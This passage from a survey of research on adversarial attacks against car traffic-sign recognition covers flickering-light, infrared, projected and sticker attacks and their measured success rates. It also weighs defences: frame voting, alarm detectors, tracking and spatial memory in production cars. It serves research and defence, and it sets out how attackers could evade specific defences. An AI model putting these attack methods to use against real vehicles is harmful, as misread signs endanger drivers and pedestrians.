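Guo and colleagues drove a car towards a stop sign at about 10 km/h in partly cloudy daytime weather. The camera, a model from the reference design for Baidu's Apollo self-driving system, had the whole sign in view from 32 to 10 metres away. YOLO found the sign, and a small classifier trained on GTSRB labelled the cropped image. Without an attack, the classifier labelled the test signs correctly in every frame.

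The table gives average results for attacks designed with white-box access. The unstabilised version uses the approach of Sayles and colleagues. The "fixed position" version is GhostStripe2 designed for a single car position, without the adjustment for movement. "Same wrong label" means the target label for both versions of GhostStripe2 and the most frequent wrong label for the others.

| Version | In step with the frame rate | Pattern follows the sign | Frames with any wrong label | Frames with the same wrong label |
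|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstabilised | No | No | 54.5% | 22.4% |
| GhostStripe1 | Yes | Yes | 81.5% | About 50% |
| GhostStripe2, fixed position | Yes | No | 48.2% | 35.3% |
| GhostStripe2 | Yes | Yes | At least 89.5% in every run | 83.2% |

The unstabilised attack caused errors in more than half of the frames, but at these average rates a plurality vote would still return "stop". That label received 45.5% of the readings, about twice as many as the most frequent wrong label. A strict majority vote would return no label.

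Guo and colleagues also measured how much the labels varied within 1.5 seconds, using entropy, which is zero if every label is the same. The unstabilised attack had an average entropy of 2.55. If this is in bits, as is usual, the labels varied as much as nearly six equally frequent labels would.

The fixed-position version had a much lower entropy, 0.50, but produced the target in only about a third of frames. Its readings were steady within short periods, but for much of the approach the sign was consistently read correctly.

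The paper's headline result, up to 94% of frames read as one wrong class, comes from GhostStripe1's best run. The average was about 50%, so whether the wrong class would win a strict majority varied from run to run. It would usually win a plurality vote, because Stop received only 18.5% of the readings on average.

GhostStripe2 produced the target in 97% of frames in its best run and 56.6% in its worst, so every run would have won a majority vote over all its frames. Only 35% of GhostStripe1's runs matched that worst result.

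Holding the stripes still can also work against the attacker. In preparatory tests, the light sequence used for GhostStripe1 caused an error from 87.2% of possible starting points. If a run begins at one of the others, the stripes may stay in a harmless position for the whole approach. A few such runs would lower the average, which may explain why GhostStripe1's average rate of wrong readings was 81.5% although the median was 96.8%.

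### Distance, light and the choice of sign

GhostStripe2 was weakest when the sign first came into view, and 46.7% of those frames were given the target label. Within 25 metres, the rate stayed above 80%. A distant sign covers fewer rows of the image, so the camera records it in less time and the stripes are less distinct. Speeds of 10, 20 and 30 km/h made no noticeable difference.

In a laboratory model of the road, brighter surroundings weakened the attack. Guo and colleagues suggest that an attacker may have to avoid places where direct sunlight falls on the sign. Longer camera exposures also weakened the attack, and at the longest one tested, the classifier did not return the target label at any distance. The team argues that car cameras normally use short exposures to prevent motion blur, and that these also help the attack.

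Some signs were more vulnerable than others because the pattern can only consist of horizontal stripes. With a stationary camera 16 metres away, GhostStripe1 caused errors in 89.8% of frames for a stop sign but only 54.8% for a yield sign. When the attacker could query the classifier but not see inside it, the rate for the yield sign fell to zero.

GhostStripe also needs more information about the victim's camera than the other light attacks tested from a moving car. The attacker has to know the camera's focal length, sensor size, resolution and frame rate, estimate its exposure, and have access to the recognition model. Each system can attack only one approaching car at a time. Guo and colleagues could not test how a car would respond to the false readings, because they found no publicly available driving software that acts on signs recognised during the drive.

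### Infrared patterns that do not flicker

An attacker can avoid the timing problem by using constant light. In the 2026 conference paper *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues project a fixed pattern of near-infrared light onto a sign. People cannot see it, but a camera without an infrared filter records it as a change of colour. As with a sticker, EOT keeps the reading stable, here with simulated changes in distance, angle, brightness, alignment and motion blur.

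With a stationary camera, the researchers tested ten patterns for each kind of attack from 4 to 9 metres along the road, at angles of roughly 10° to 27°. The success rate was 100% at most positions, but in the attack that turned a speed limit into a higher one, only five of the ten patterns worked at one of the steeper angles. Infrared reflections also reduced success at some of the more distant positions.

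They then drove past the signs, starting 30 metres away. The table gives the share of cropped frames in which each attack succeeded.

| Aim of the attack | At 10 km/h | At 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit read as a lower limit | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Speed limit read as a higher limit | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any wrong label | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Sign not detected | 79.8% | 85.7% |

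The three targeted attacks would all win a majority vote over these frames. The hiding attack might fail against a car that accepts a sign after only a few detections, because the detector still found the sign in 14% to 20% of frames.

Zimmer and colleagues argue that defences which look for inconsistent readings would have little effect, and cite a sequence of 163 frames in which only one deviated. This matches their best result, 99.4%, but in the stop-sign attack at 30 km/h about one frame in six deviated. The 163 frames may not cover the whole approach, because at 30 frames a second a car travelling at 10 km/h would record about 280 frames between 30 and 4 metres. The paper does not give the frame rate, so a lower frame rate could also explain the difference.

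The attacker needs to know little about the camera except that it lacks an infrared filter. In a test with the camera model used for GhostStripe, nine of ten patterns still worked. Zimmer and colleagues designed the patterns by querying a classifier, without seeing its internal parameters. In simulation, patterns designed against a small sign classifier also caused errors in three larger networks 58% to 75% of the time.

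Ambient light is the main limit on these attacks. The stationary outdoor tests took place at about 1,000 lux, a measure of the light falling on a surface. In simulations with German signs, the success rate for getting a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign fell from 76% at 10 lux to 1% at 5,000 lux. Hiding signs from YOLO v8 still worked 85% of the time at 5,000 lux, but a sunny day is much brighter, at roughly 18,000 lux.

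Infrared attacks can also depend on the camera's exposure time. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) use a rotating row of infrared lights to draw a pattern in front of the sign. The camera records the whole pattern only if its exposure lasts at least one rotation, and otherwise captures a fragment. This limits the attack to dawn or night, when exposures are longer, whereas GhostStripe needs short exposures.

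### Projecting a visible pattern

In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) used an ordinary projector to hide a stop sign from detectors and make classifiers miss it. People can see the projected pattern, but the attacker can switch it on for one car and off for the next. The team optimised a single image over simulated views and kept it unchanged as the car approached. The image consists of coarse blocks of colour so that it works at different distances.

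Projected light mixes with the sign's own colours, so a pattern that works on a computer may look different on a red sign. The researchers projected sample colours onto the sign and trained a small model to predict what a camera would record. They used a webcam to collect this data and a phone to test the attack, so the attack did not depend on measuring the victim's camera.

The indoor tests covered distances of 1 to 12 metres and angles of up to 30° to either side. At 120 lux, YOLO v3 missed the sign in every frame, and Mask R-CNN, a slower two-stage detector, missed it in 97% of frames. At 600 lux, slightly brighter than a typical office, YOLO v3 missed it in 18% of frames and Mask R-CNN in 0.4%.

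The drive-by test took place shortly before sunset at about 120 lux. The projections succeeded in every frame against LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, and in more than 77% of frames against the two detectors. These rates are high enough to win a majority vote over the distances tested, but only in dim light.

The table compares the three attacks tested from a moving car. The last column shows how many of the example approach's 25 readings each test covers.

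| Attack | How the reading stays stable | Distance and speed | Ambient light | Knowledge of the camera | Readings covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GhostStripe | Light adjusts to the camera and the car's position | 32 to 10 m, 10 to 30 km/h | Partly cloudy daytime | Detailed specifications, plus frame timing for GhostStripe2 | 7 or 8 |
| Zimmer and colleagues | Fixed pattern optimised over simulated views | From 30 m, 10 and 30 km/h | About 1,000 lux in stationary tests | No infrared filter | Up to 10 |
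| SLAP | Fixed pattern optimised over simulated views and projected colours | 18 to 7 m, 10 to 15 km/h | About 120 lux | No exact specifications | About 4 |

Like most of the sticker tests, none of these covers the 13 readings needed for a majority.

### Changes to the camera and the model

Guo and colleagues propose replacing the rolling shutter with a global one. All rows would then record the same light, so flickering could change the sign's overall colour or brightness but not create stripes. Another option is to expose the rows in random order, which would scatter the pattern across the image. Both changes would raise manufacturers' costs, and neither would stop a constant infrared or visible projection.

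An infrared filter would block the patterns of Zimmer and colleagues, but not GhostStripe or SLAP, which use visible light. Kühr and colleagues recommend such filters, but Zimmer and colleagues object that they add cost and make cameras less useful in the dark. Zimmer and colleagues also tried putting infrared-absorbing film on the sign, but it made the sign harder to recognise in ordinary light.

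A second camera could expose a false reading, because GhostStripe targets one camera and usually fails on another with different specifications. This helps only if the car compares the two cameras' readings. If it normally relies on the main camera and uses the other as a backup, the attacker can focus on the main one. Guo and colleagues also suggest checking signs against a digital map, although maps can be out of date or incomplete.

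Retraining the model on attacked images is cheaper than changing the camera. Lovisotto and colleagues found that retraining cut SLAP's success at 120 lux from nearly 100% to 20% on GTSRB-CNN and to 0.06% on LISA-CNN. Accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than half a percentage point. However, they did not test projections designed against the retrained models.

Zimmer and colleagues instead try to detect the attack by counting the separate shapes in the image, because their patterns add many edges to a sign. This worked almost perfectly with a stationary camera, but from a moving car it missed about a quarter of the attacked images. If the car discarded the flagged images and voted only over the rest, the wrong label could still win. The detector would therefore be more useful if repeated warnings made the car stop relying on its reading of the sign altogether.

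## How well have voting defences done in tests?

In 2017, Lu and colleagues proposed a vote that counts the labels from successive frames. Researchers have since tested other kinds of vote, which count how many frames look attacked, use older photographs of the same sign, or combine the answers of several models. Trackers and motion checks also use many frames to correct errors in a few, but without voting.

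### Voting on labels

Direct evidence on label voting is scarce. Eykholt et al., Chen et al. and Guo et al. designed attacks to work from many views, but they published the share of frames in which each attack worked, not the result of a vote. Judging by those rates, most of these attacks would probably have defeated a label vote over the distances tested.

Kaur and colleagues came closest to testing majority voting directly. They filmed signs carrying RP2 stickers, and LISA-CNN classified the sign correctly in 1.6% of frames for stop signs, 0.5% for "speed limit 35" signs and 22.3% for yield signs. For clean signs, it was correct in 94% to 99% of frames. These figures are averages over several videos, so the correct label might have won a vote in one of the yield videos, but it was far too rare to win for the stop signs.

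### Voting on alarms

Kaur and colleagues recorded these videos to test VisionGuard*, which votes on whether the sign looks attacked. It first checks each frame separately:

1. The classifier gives the image a probability for every label.
2. The software brightens the image, and the classifier processes it again.
3. The software measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ.
4. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the software flags the frame.

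Brightening a clean stop sign should hardly change the classifier's output, but it often disrupts the effect of a sticker. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(g, g′) = sum over all labels c of g(c) × log(g(c) ÷ g′(c))

Here g(c) is the probability of label c before brightening and g′(c) is the probability afterwards. The result is zero if the probabilities don't change. Swapping g and g′ gives a different value, so the software calculates both and uses the smaller one.

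The choice of threshold is a compromise between missed attacks and false alarms. The threshold chosen for LISA-CNN flagged 80% of attacked signs in a separate set of images, but also 19% of clean ones. VisionGuard* is meant to reduce both kinds of error by raising the alarm only if at least half of the frames in the voting window are flagged.

The team filmed the signs in daylight with a phone at 30 frames a second. The videos last 12 seconds on average and start about 15 metres from the sign. The table shows how often LISA-CNN classified each sign correctly, and how often VisionGuard* was right about whether the sign had been attacked.

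| Sign | Label correct | Alarm correct, single frame | Alarm correct, window of 10 | Alarm correct, all frames so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop | 93.8% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 93.0% |
| Clean speed limit 35 | 93.8% | 85.4% | 87.4% | 98.6% |
| Clean yield | 99.2% | 92.6% | 97.0% | 100% |
| Attacked stop | 1.6% | 97.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Attacked speed limit 35 | 0.5% | 95.8% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
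| Attacked yield | 22.3% | 86.3% | 89.8% | 83.3% |

VisionGuard* therefore detected attacks that a label vote would have missed. An alarm doesn't identify the real sign, though, so the car still needs a safe way to respond.

False alarms are the main weakness. With a window of 10, VisionGuard* wrongly flagged clean stop signs 11.4% of the time, while the classifier misread them 6.2% of the time. Attacked signs are presumably very rare on real roads. If one stop sign in 10,000 were attacked and the 11.4% rate applied to each clean sign, VisionGuard* would raise about 1,100 false alarms for every real attack.

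For attacked yield signs, voting over a window of 30 frames raised accuracy to 90.2%, but voting over all the frames lowered it to 83.3%. The drop could happen if most single-frame results in one video were wrong, because a vote over all its frames would then make nearly every result for that video wrong and lower the average.

Kaur and colleagues saw a clearer case of this when they replaced the brightness test with a detector that compares the classifier's labels before and after removing noise from the image. On attacked speed-limit signs, this detector was right in 34% of single frames. Voting over all frames so far lowered its accuracy to 11%, as the jury theorem predicts.

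### How many frames does the alarm need?

Kaur and colleagues also calculated a window length that guarantees the vote is more accurate than a single frame. Suppose the single-frame alarm is correct with probability p > 1/2, and the window has L independent frames. On average, Lp of the results are correct. The vote can fail only if the number of correct results falls below L/2, which is L(2p − 1)/2 below the average.

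Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of such a shortfall. For L independent yes-or-no results, the chance that the total differs from its average by d or more is at most 2 × exp(−2d²/L). Replacing d with L(2p − 1)/2 gives:

P(vote is wrong) ≤ 2 × exp(−L(2p − 1)²/2)

The vote is better than a single frame if this limit is below 1 − p, the error rate of a single frame. Solving for L gives:

L > 2 × [ln 2 − ln(1 − p)] ÷ (2p − 1)²

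The formula requires more than 80 frames when single-frame accuracy is 60%, and more than nine when it is 90%. The caption of the paper's graph gives about half those numbers, 40.24 and 4.69, apparently because the calculation left out the 2 at the start of the formula.

Even the correct values are much higher than necessary if the frames are independent. With an accuracy of 60%, a vote over three frames is right 64.8% of the time, and one over 81 frames is right about 97% of the time. The formula gives such high values because it uses Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't calculate the exact chance of a wrong vote but sets an upper limit that holds for any independent results of this kind. The limit also covers the chance of getting far more correct frames than average, which does no harm.

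Real frames are not independent, so the formula can also overstate the benefit of voting. In the videos of clean stop signs, the alarm was wrong in 12.6% of single frames. If these errors were independent, a vote over 10 frames would be wrong less than 1% of the time, but VisionGuard* was wrong 11.4% of the time.

How the team filmed the signs helps explain this. If the camera covered the whole 15 metres in 12 seconds, it moved at walking pace, and ten frames spanned only about 40 centimetres. The frames in a window were therefore nearly identical. A car at 20 mph would cover that distance in about a twentieth of a second.

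### Voting over photographs from other years

Older photographs of a sign avoid much of this problem, because a sticker added today cannot affect a picture taken last year. *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (Etim and Szefer, 2024) takes these photographs from Google Street View. The car looks up its location, retrieves three past images of the sign, classifies them along with the current one, and takes a majority vote of the four labels.

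The test covered five American signs: stop, yield, merge, turn right and pedestrian crossing. The researchers digitally added a shadow to the current image of each, which made the classifier, LISA-CNN, misread all five with 78% to 94% confidence. The classifier read all 15 older images correctly, so the vote corrected every error. An alternative defence, training the classifier on images with such shadows, corrected only two of the five.

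The perfect score is weak evidence of how strong an attack the defence can withstand, because three correct old labels always outvote one wrong new label, whatever the attacker does to the current image. The old photographs can also be out of date, as a digital map can. If the authorities change a speed limit, the old photographs will outvote the new sign.

Etim and Szefer suggest a warning when the current label differs from the labels of past images, and another when there are too few past images. The second warning would be needed for new signs and for places without Street View. Automatically downloaded images were often too low in resolution, so they had to take screenshots of some signs manually. A car would need a better source of images and a way to find the right sign at a junction with several.

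### Voting among models

Several models can also vote on a single image. *A Hybrid Defense Method against Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers* (Khan, Chowdhury and Khan, 2022) combines two large image classifiers, Inception-V3 and ResNet-152, with software that reads text. If the software finds words that belong to a known sign, the system uses them to identify the sign. Otherwise, it makes random crops of the image, sends eight to Inception-V3 and ten to ResNet-152, and chooses the most frequent of the 18 labels.

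Tests of the system used 1,451 images covering 18 types of American sign. The attacks were all untargeted and altered the images digitally. The momentum and projected-gradient attacks change the image in many small steps, while the Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a small change that still causes a misclassification. The table gives the share of signs classified correctly.

| Attack | Inception-V3 alone | Vote over eight crops by Inception-V3 | Full system |
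|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Fast sign method | 75% | 84% | 89% |
| Momentum | 10% | 53% | 87% |
| Projected gradient | 8% | 58% | 87% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 13% | 89% | 89% |

Voting over crops countered the Carlini–Wagner attack but left more than 40% of signs misread under the momentum and projected-gradient attacks. All eight crops contain most of the same perturbation and go through the same model, so the model tends to make the same error on each. Adding the second model and the text reader improved the defence considerably, though the published results do not separate their effects.

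The remaining errors were spread unevenly across sign types. Under the projected-gradient attack, the system recognised 97% of stop signs but only 64% of roundabout signs, which usually have no text. It recognised 73% of "speed limit 65" signs and sometimes labelled them "speed limit 55". About half of the signs it labelled "pedestrian crossing" were something else.

Khan and colleagues chose the text reader because their attacks spread faint noise over the whole image and leave the words legible. A sticker over the letters would be a harder test. The team did not test printed signs or video, so their results show how a vote can correct one image, but not whether it would keep doing so as a car approaches.

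### Tracking as a filter

A tracker can protect against short gaps in detection by keeping a known object in memory. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* that the tracker starts following an object after it has been detected in a set number of frames in a row, and drops it after a set number without a match. For a camera running at 30 frames a second, they cite recommended values of six frames to start and 60 to drop.

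To erase an object that the car is already tracking, a hiding attack has to work for 60 frames in a row, or two seconds. Jia and colleagues express this as a success rate of more than 98%, which no published attack had reached. Even 98% would often be too low, because if the frames were independent, such an attack would succeed in all 60 only about 30% of the time.

The tracker gives no such protection if the attack works from the moment the sign comes into view, because tracking begins only after the detector finds the sign in six consecutive frames. If the attack hides the sign in 80% of frames, the chance of six consecutive detections during the 256-frame example approach is only about 1%, again assuming independence.

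### Checks on movement and consistency

A wrong label can also conflict with how an object moves. PercepGuard, which Man, Muller and colleagues (2023) present in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, detects misclassification by checking for this conflict. A neural network predicts what kind of object is present from only the position and size of its box in successive frames. If the prediction differs from the detector's label, the system raises an alarm. Five frames are enough for this check, and about 5% of ordinary objects cause false alarms.

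In road tests, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks that used a monitor or projector to show images and adversarial patterns on the back of a vehicle. Some of the images were of stop signs, and PercepGuard caught every one that the detector had accepted as real, because a stop sign that moves with the car in front is suspicious.

PercepGuard is much less useful when an attacker alters a real sign. A stop sign and a speed-limit sign both stand still at the roadside, so their bounding boxes move through the image in the same way. In Man and colleagues' simulated data, all traffic signs form a single class. The check could therefore detect a sign labelled as a person, but not one speed limit read as another.

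Other researchers have found weaker results even for vehicles. *Fight Fire with Fire*, a 2023 paper on defensive patches, reports that PercepGuard's F1 score was 0.781 on 147 sequences in which a detector mistook cars for pedestrians. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) shifted the bounding boxes slightly without changing the label, and PercepGuard flagged only four of 400 scenes.

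A sudden change of label can also reveal an attack. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) describes a driving system that gives a language model seven successive frames of data. In one case, a sign was labelled as a stop sign in the first three frames, and the attacker changed the label to a speed limit in the last four. The system detected the conflict and slowed down, whereas a majority vote would have returned the speed limit by four to three. But a sticker is on the sign from the start, so there may be no earlier correct readings to compare with.

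More recent designs compare additional sources. *AD$^2$* (2026) trains a model to find inconsistencies between overlapping cameras and between successive frames. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares a detector's boxes with the object outlines produced by a second model. Checks across frames would do little against steady attacks such as the infrared patterns of Zimmer and colleagues.

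### Attackers who know about the defence

A fair test of a defence includes an attacker who designs the attack with that defence in mind. Label voting has had something close to such a test, because RP2's designers expected cars to use voting.

VisionGuard* has not been tested against an attacker who tries to avoid its alarm. Kaur and colleagues used stickers designed only to fool the classifier. An attacker could also optimise the sticker so that the classifier's output stays the same when the image gets brighter. If this worked, voting would offer little protection, because the same sticker appears in every frame and the attacker would only have to avoid the alarm in more than half of them.

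Khan and colleagues call their attacks white-box, but they calculated all of them against Inception-V3 alone. ResNet-152 has 10 of the 18 votes, so it decides the result whenever its labels all agree. An attacker who knew the whole system would target both models and the text reader, and the tests did not measure how much accuracy would remain. Etim and Szefer assume that the attacker cannot change the stored photographs or the car's GPS position. Under those assumptions, the attacker's best option is to choose a sign with no stored photographs.

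Tracking did much worse once the attacker took it into account. Jia and colleagues hid a vehicle from the detector and also made the detector report a false box slightly to one side. The tracker followed the false box and lost the real vehicle. This worked nearly every time after three attacked frames, compared with at most 25% of the time for hiding alone. The tests were digital and used vehicles in 20 video clips. For a sign, the direct effect might last only the six frames needed to start a new track, but the new track would start with no votes, so the car would lose the correct readings it had already collected.

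Man and colleagues tested PercepGuard against attackers who knew its internal parameters and tried to change the bounding box's movement as well as the label. With the largest patch, the detection rate fell from 100% to 86%. When the attacker could alter almost everything in the image except the sky, it fell to 42%. In simulated driving, adding the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object raised detection to 99% for the patch and 97% for the larger area. If the attacker could also falsify both speed measurements, detection of the patch fell to 73%.

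Some of the same researchers later built a defence that checks the objects a tracker follows, and they also tested it against attackers who knew about it. Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) report in *VOGUES* that these attackers needed perturbations 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on tracking.

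## Do production cars vote, and what do attacks do to them?

The 2017 papers on both sides of the argument treated voting as a reasonable assumption. The assumption is hard to check because, as Wang and colleagues point out, there is no general method for reverse-engineering commercial sign recognition. Researchers instead show a car a sign and see what the dashboard displays.

In the cars that Wang and colleagues tested, the dashboard doesn't show how many frames the car needed to recognise a sign or whether the labels for those frames agreed. A new speed limit appears only when the car is halfway past the sign. One car displays a stop sign from when it detects the sign until it has passed it.

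### What the cars remember

The study covered four cars from model years 2023 and 2024, labelled C1 to C4. The researchers do not identify them, but name five candidates: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. C1 recognises stop signs but not speed limits, C3 and C4 recognise speed limits but not stop signs, and C2 recognises both.

The team tested each car's memory by parking it, showing it a roadside sign for one or three seconds and then hiding the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove the car past where the sign had been. C2, C3 and C4 displayed the speed limit as they passed that spot in all three runs of every version of the test. C2 also kept the stop sign in memory until it had passed the spot. C1 never retained the stop sign, even when the wait was only 20 seconds.

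An ordinary tracker keeps an object for about three seconds at most after detection stops. The team concluded that three of the four cars use spatial memorisation, storing a sign's type and position until they pass it.

This result rules out a vote that requires a detection in more than half of all frames, because the car would have dropped a sign it saw for one second and then missed for 60. The car could still vote before storing a sign, since one second at 30 frames a second gives it more than enough frames for a short voting window. It could also count only the frames in which it detected a sign, since no frame in this test showed a different one. The experiment therefore shows that these cars can accept a sign within a second, but not that a single reading is enough.

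### How brief can a false sign be?

Experiments with "phantoms", images projected or shown on a screen to a car, give shorter times. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, a separate driver-assistance device. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), which summarises a magazine article about the work, says that 0.42 seconds was enough to fool the Tesla and 0.125 seconds was enough to fool the Mobileye. At 30 frames a second, that would be about 13 and four frames, respectively.

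For the Tesla measurement, the team projected stop signs onto a screen 2 metres in front of the car. The car detected every sign shown for longer than 0.416 seconds, and it may have detected some shown for less time.

The blog post *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”*, from the security company Kaspersky, attributes the delay to a trigger threshold that prevents false alarms from things like dirt on the lens. The threshold could be a vote, a number of consecutive detections or some other rule. A car at 60 km/h travels about 2 metres in 0.125 seconds, so if the Mobileye device does vote, its window can be very short, and a perturbation would have to work over only a few metres to win the vote.

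In *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) also report a test on a moving car. They added a stop sign to half a second of an advertisement and played it on a television in the road, and a Tesla driving on Autopilot stopped. (The project page gives 125 milliseconds, but the paper describes 500.) In the example approach, half a second is about 6% of the time the car has to read the sign. A false sign that brief would lose a majority vote over all the frames, but it could win one over a short window.

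Nassi, Nassi and colleagues found that the Mobileye device rejected projected signs with the wrong shape but accepted ones with the wrong colours. *bAdvertisement* (2022) reports that the device also accepted signs hidden in printed advertisements, which remain visible for the whole approach.

### How memory changes the odds

If a car remembers any sign it accepts, a hiding attack has to prevent acceptance throughout the approach, while an appearing attack needs to succeed only once. Wang and colleagues express this in two formulas:

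SysHA (success of a hiding attack) = product over all distance bands i of fᵢ^k

SysAA (success of an appearing attack) = 1 − product over all distance bands i of (1 − fᵢ)^k

where k = d ÷ (n × v × t)

The researchers divide d, the distance over which the system can normally detect the sign, into n equal bands, and fᵢ is the attack's per-frame success rate in band i. The car travels at speed v and needs at least time t to store a sign, so the exponent k is the number of opportunities to store the sign in each band.

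Suppose a car travels at 10 metres a second, can detect a sign from 30 metres and needs one second to store it. With three bands of 10 metres, k is 1. If an attack succeeds in 90%, 90% and 30% of frames in the three bands, its average is 70%, enough to win a majority vote over all the frames. With memory, the results are very different:

- A hiding attack succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3, or 24%.
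- An appearing attack succeeds with probability 1 − (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.7), or 99%.

If the car needs only half a second to store a sign, it has six opportunities instead of three. The hiding attack's chance of success falls to 6%, and the appearing attack's rises above 99.9%.

The next table compares memory with a majority vote when there are five opportunities and the attack has the same chance of success at each. Each opportunity counts as one reading in the vote.

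| Chance of success at each opportunity | Hiding attack, car with memory | Either attack, majority vote | Appearing attack, car with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 16% | 83% |
| 50% | 3% | 50% | 97% |
| 70% | 17% | 84% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 59% | 99% | more than 99.9% |

Both formulas assume that the opportunities are independent, although neighbouring views of a sign are similar. They also treat the share of frames in which an attack works as its chance of succeeding for a whole opportunity. Suppose an attack hides the sign in 90% of frames, and the car takes 20 frames in the second it needs to store a sign. The formula gives the attack a 90% chance of preventing the car from storing the sign in that second. If the frames were independent, the chance would be 12% if one detection were enough to store the sign, and nearly 100% if the car needed detections in most of the frames. The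 right figure depends on how the car combines readings before it stores the sign, which the experiments did not establish.

### Thirty attempts to hide a sign

Wang and colleagues also tested three published hiding attacks on the four cars: RP2 for detectors, Zhao and colleagues' attack, and Jia and colleagues' attack. The original code was not public, so they rebuilt each attack with help from its authors. For each type of sign, they used each attack to design one perturbation against YOLO v5 and another against Faster R-CNN, hoping that these would transfer to the cars. They drove past each of the six resulting perturbations three times.

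The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. The cars started about 50 metres from the sign and drove at 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run.

| Car | Attacks that hid the stop sign | Attacks that hid the speed limit | Remembers signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0 of 6 | Not supported | No |
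| C2 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | Not supported | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | Not supported | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Only two of the 30 combinations worked, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% when attacks were transferred to other models. Both successful combinations worked against C2's stop-sign function in all three runs. One used the RP2 perturbation designed against Faster R-CNN, although RP2 had the lowest published transfer rate of the three attacks, 18.9%. Jia and colleagues' attack had the highest, 89.8%, but failed on every car.

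Three runs per combination are enough to show that an attack can work, but too few to measure how often it does. For example, an attack that succeeds on half of all drives would fail all three runs one time in eight.

The study's claim to represent at least 33.2% of systems sold in the United States in 2023 is also too strong. That figure counts all sales of the five candidate brands, including models the team did not test and one brand that was not in the study.

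### Why did most of the attacks fail?

Wang and colleagues suggest that spatial memorisation may be a major reason. To examine this, they reprinted the stop-sign attacks, measured them outdoors against research detectors and applied their formula. They averaged the results over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of 0.05 to 1 second. The transfer figures are averages over six detectors.

| Attack | Frames hidden, model known | SysHA, model known | Frames hidden, transfer | SysHA, transfer |
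|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 for detectors | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2's results show why the two measures differ. It hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where a car with memory would almost certainly store it. The 2023 driving study by Wang, Luo and colleagues found that YOLO v2, the detector used here for RP2, missed even clean stop signs beyond 20 metres. Leaving out those distances would lower RP2's average to 35% but hardly change SysHA, because SysHA multiplies success rates and the rate beyond 20 metres is nearly 1.

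SysHA can also be too strict. It counts a hiding attack as a failure even if the car does not read the stop sign until it is 8 metres away. The braking distance that Zhao and colleagues used is about 13 metres at 30 mph, so the car would display the sign but could not stop in time.

The transfer results fit the low success rate on real cars, but memory is only one possible explanation. All three attacks hid the sign in fewer than half of the frames on average, so a majority vote would also often have defeated them. C1 resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function even though it has no spatial memory. C2 has spatial memory for stop signs, yet it was the only car the attacks fooled. The cars' detectors may differ in how easily these patterns fool them.

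Driving at 5 mph also made hiding harder. If the car could detect the sign over the full 50 metres and needed one second to store it, it would have about 22 opportunities at 5 mph and fewer than four at 30 mph. An attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second would succeed about 9% of the time at 5 mph and 68% at 30 mph. The true difference is probably smaller, because a slow car's view changes little from one second to the next.

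### Changing a speed limit

When an attack makes a car misread one sign as another, the car may store either the correct sign or the false one. Wang and colleagues explain that the outcome depends on whether a later reading replaces the stored one. If the car keeps its stored reading, the farthest accepted reading determines the result. If later readings replace it, the result for a speed limit depends on the nearest one. The researchers did not test which rule the cars use.

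By day, the targeted attack by Jia and colleagues rarely worked beyond 25 metres but did well closer up. A car that kept its first label would therefore probably show the correct limit, while one that kept its last label would show the false one.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) reports the earliest road test of such attacks on a production car. The researchers, from the automotive electronics company Harman, extended the *DARTS* method and tried to make one speed limit look like another. They had no access to the car's model, so they displayed about 1,500 candidate signs on a television, photographed them from 7 to 15 metres and at up to 45° to the side, and tested the images on a classifier they had not used to design the signs. About 100 signs fooled it in more than 90% of the views in which it read the clean sign correctly.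 The team chose a smaller set of these by hand and printed them at full size.

They then drove the car around a test track for several laps at 30 to 70 km/h, at different positions in the lane and in changing daylight. They read the recognition results directly from the car's internal data network. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the system, and those signs did so on almost every lap.

This consistency suggests that the successful signs did not depend on a lucky frame or a particular line of approach. But the 40% is a share of signs, not frames, and the researchers had already selected the tested signs for stability. They counted a sign as successful if the car reported the target speed limit or if the recognition system froze for about a minute, so the published total does not show how many signs produced the target limit. They counted no reaction as a failure, although a hiding attack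 would aim for that.

### Making a sign appear

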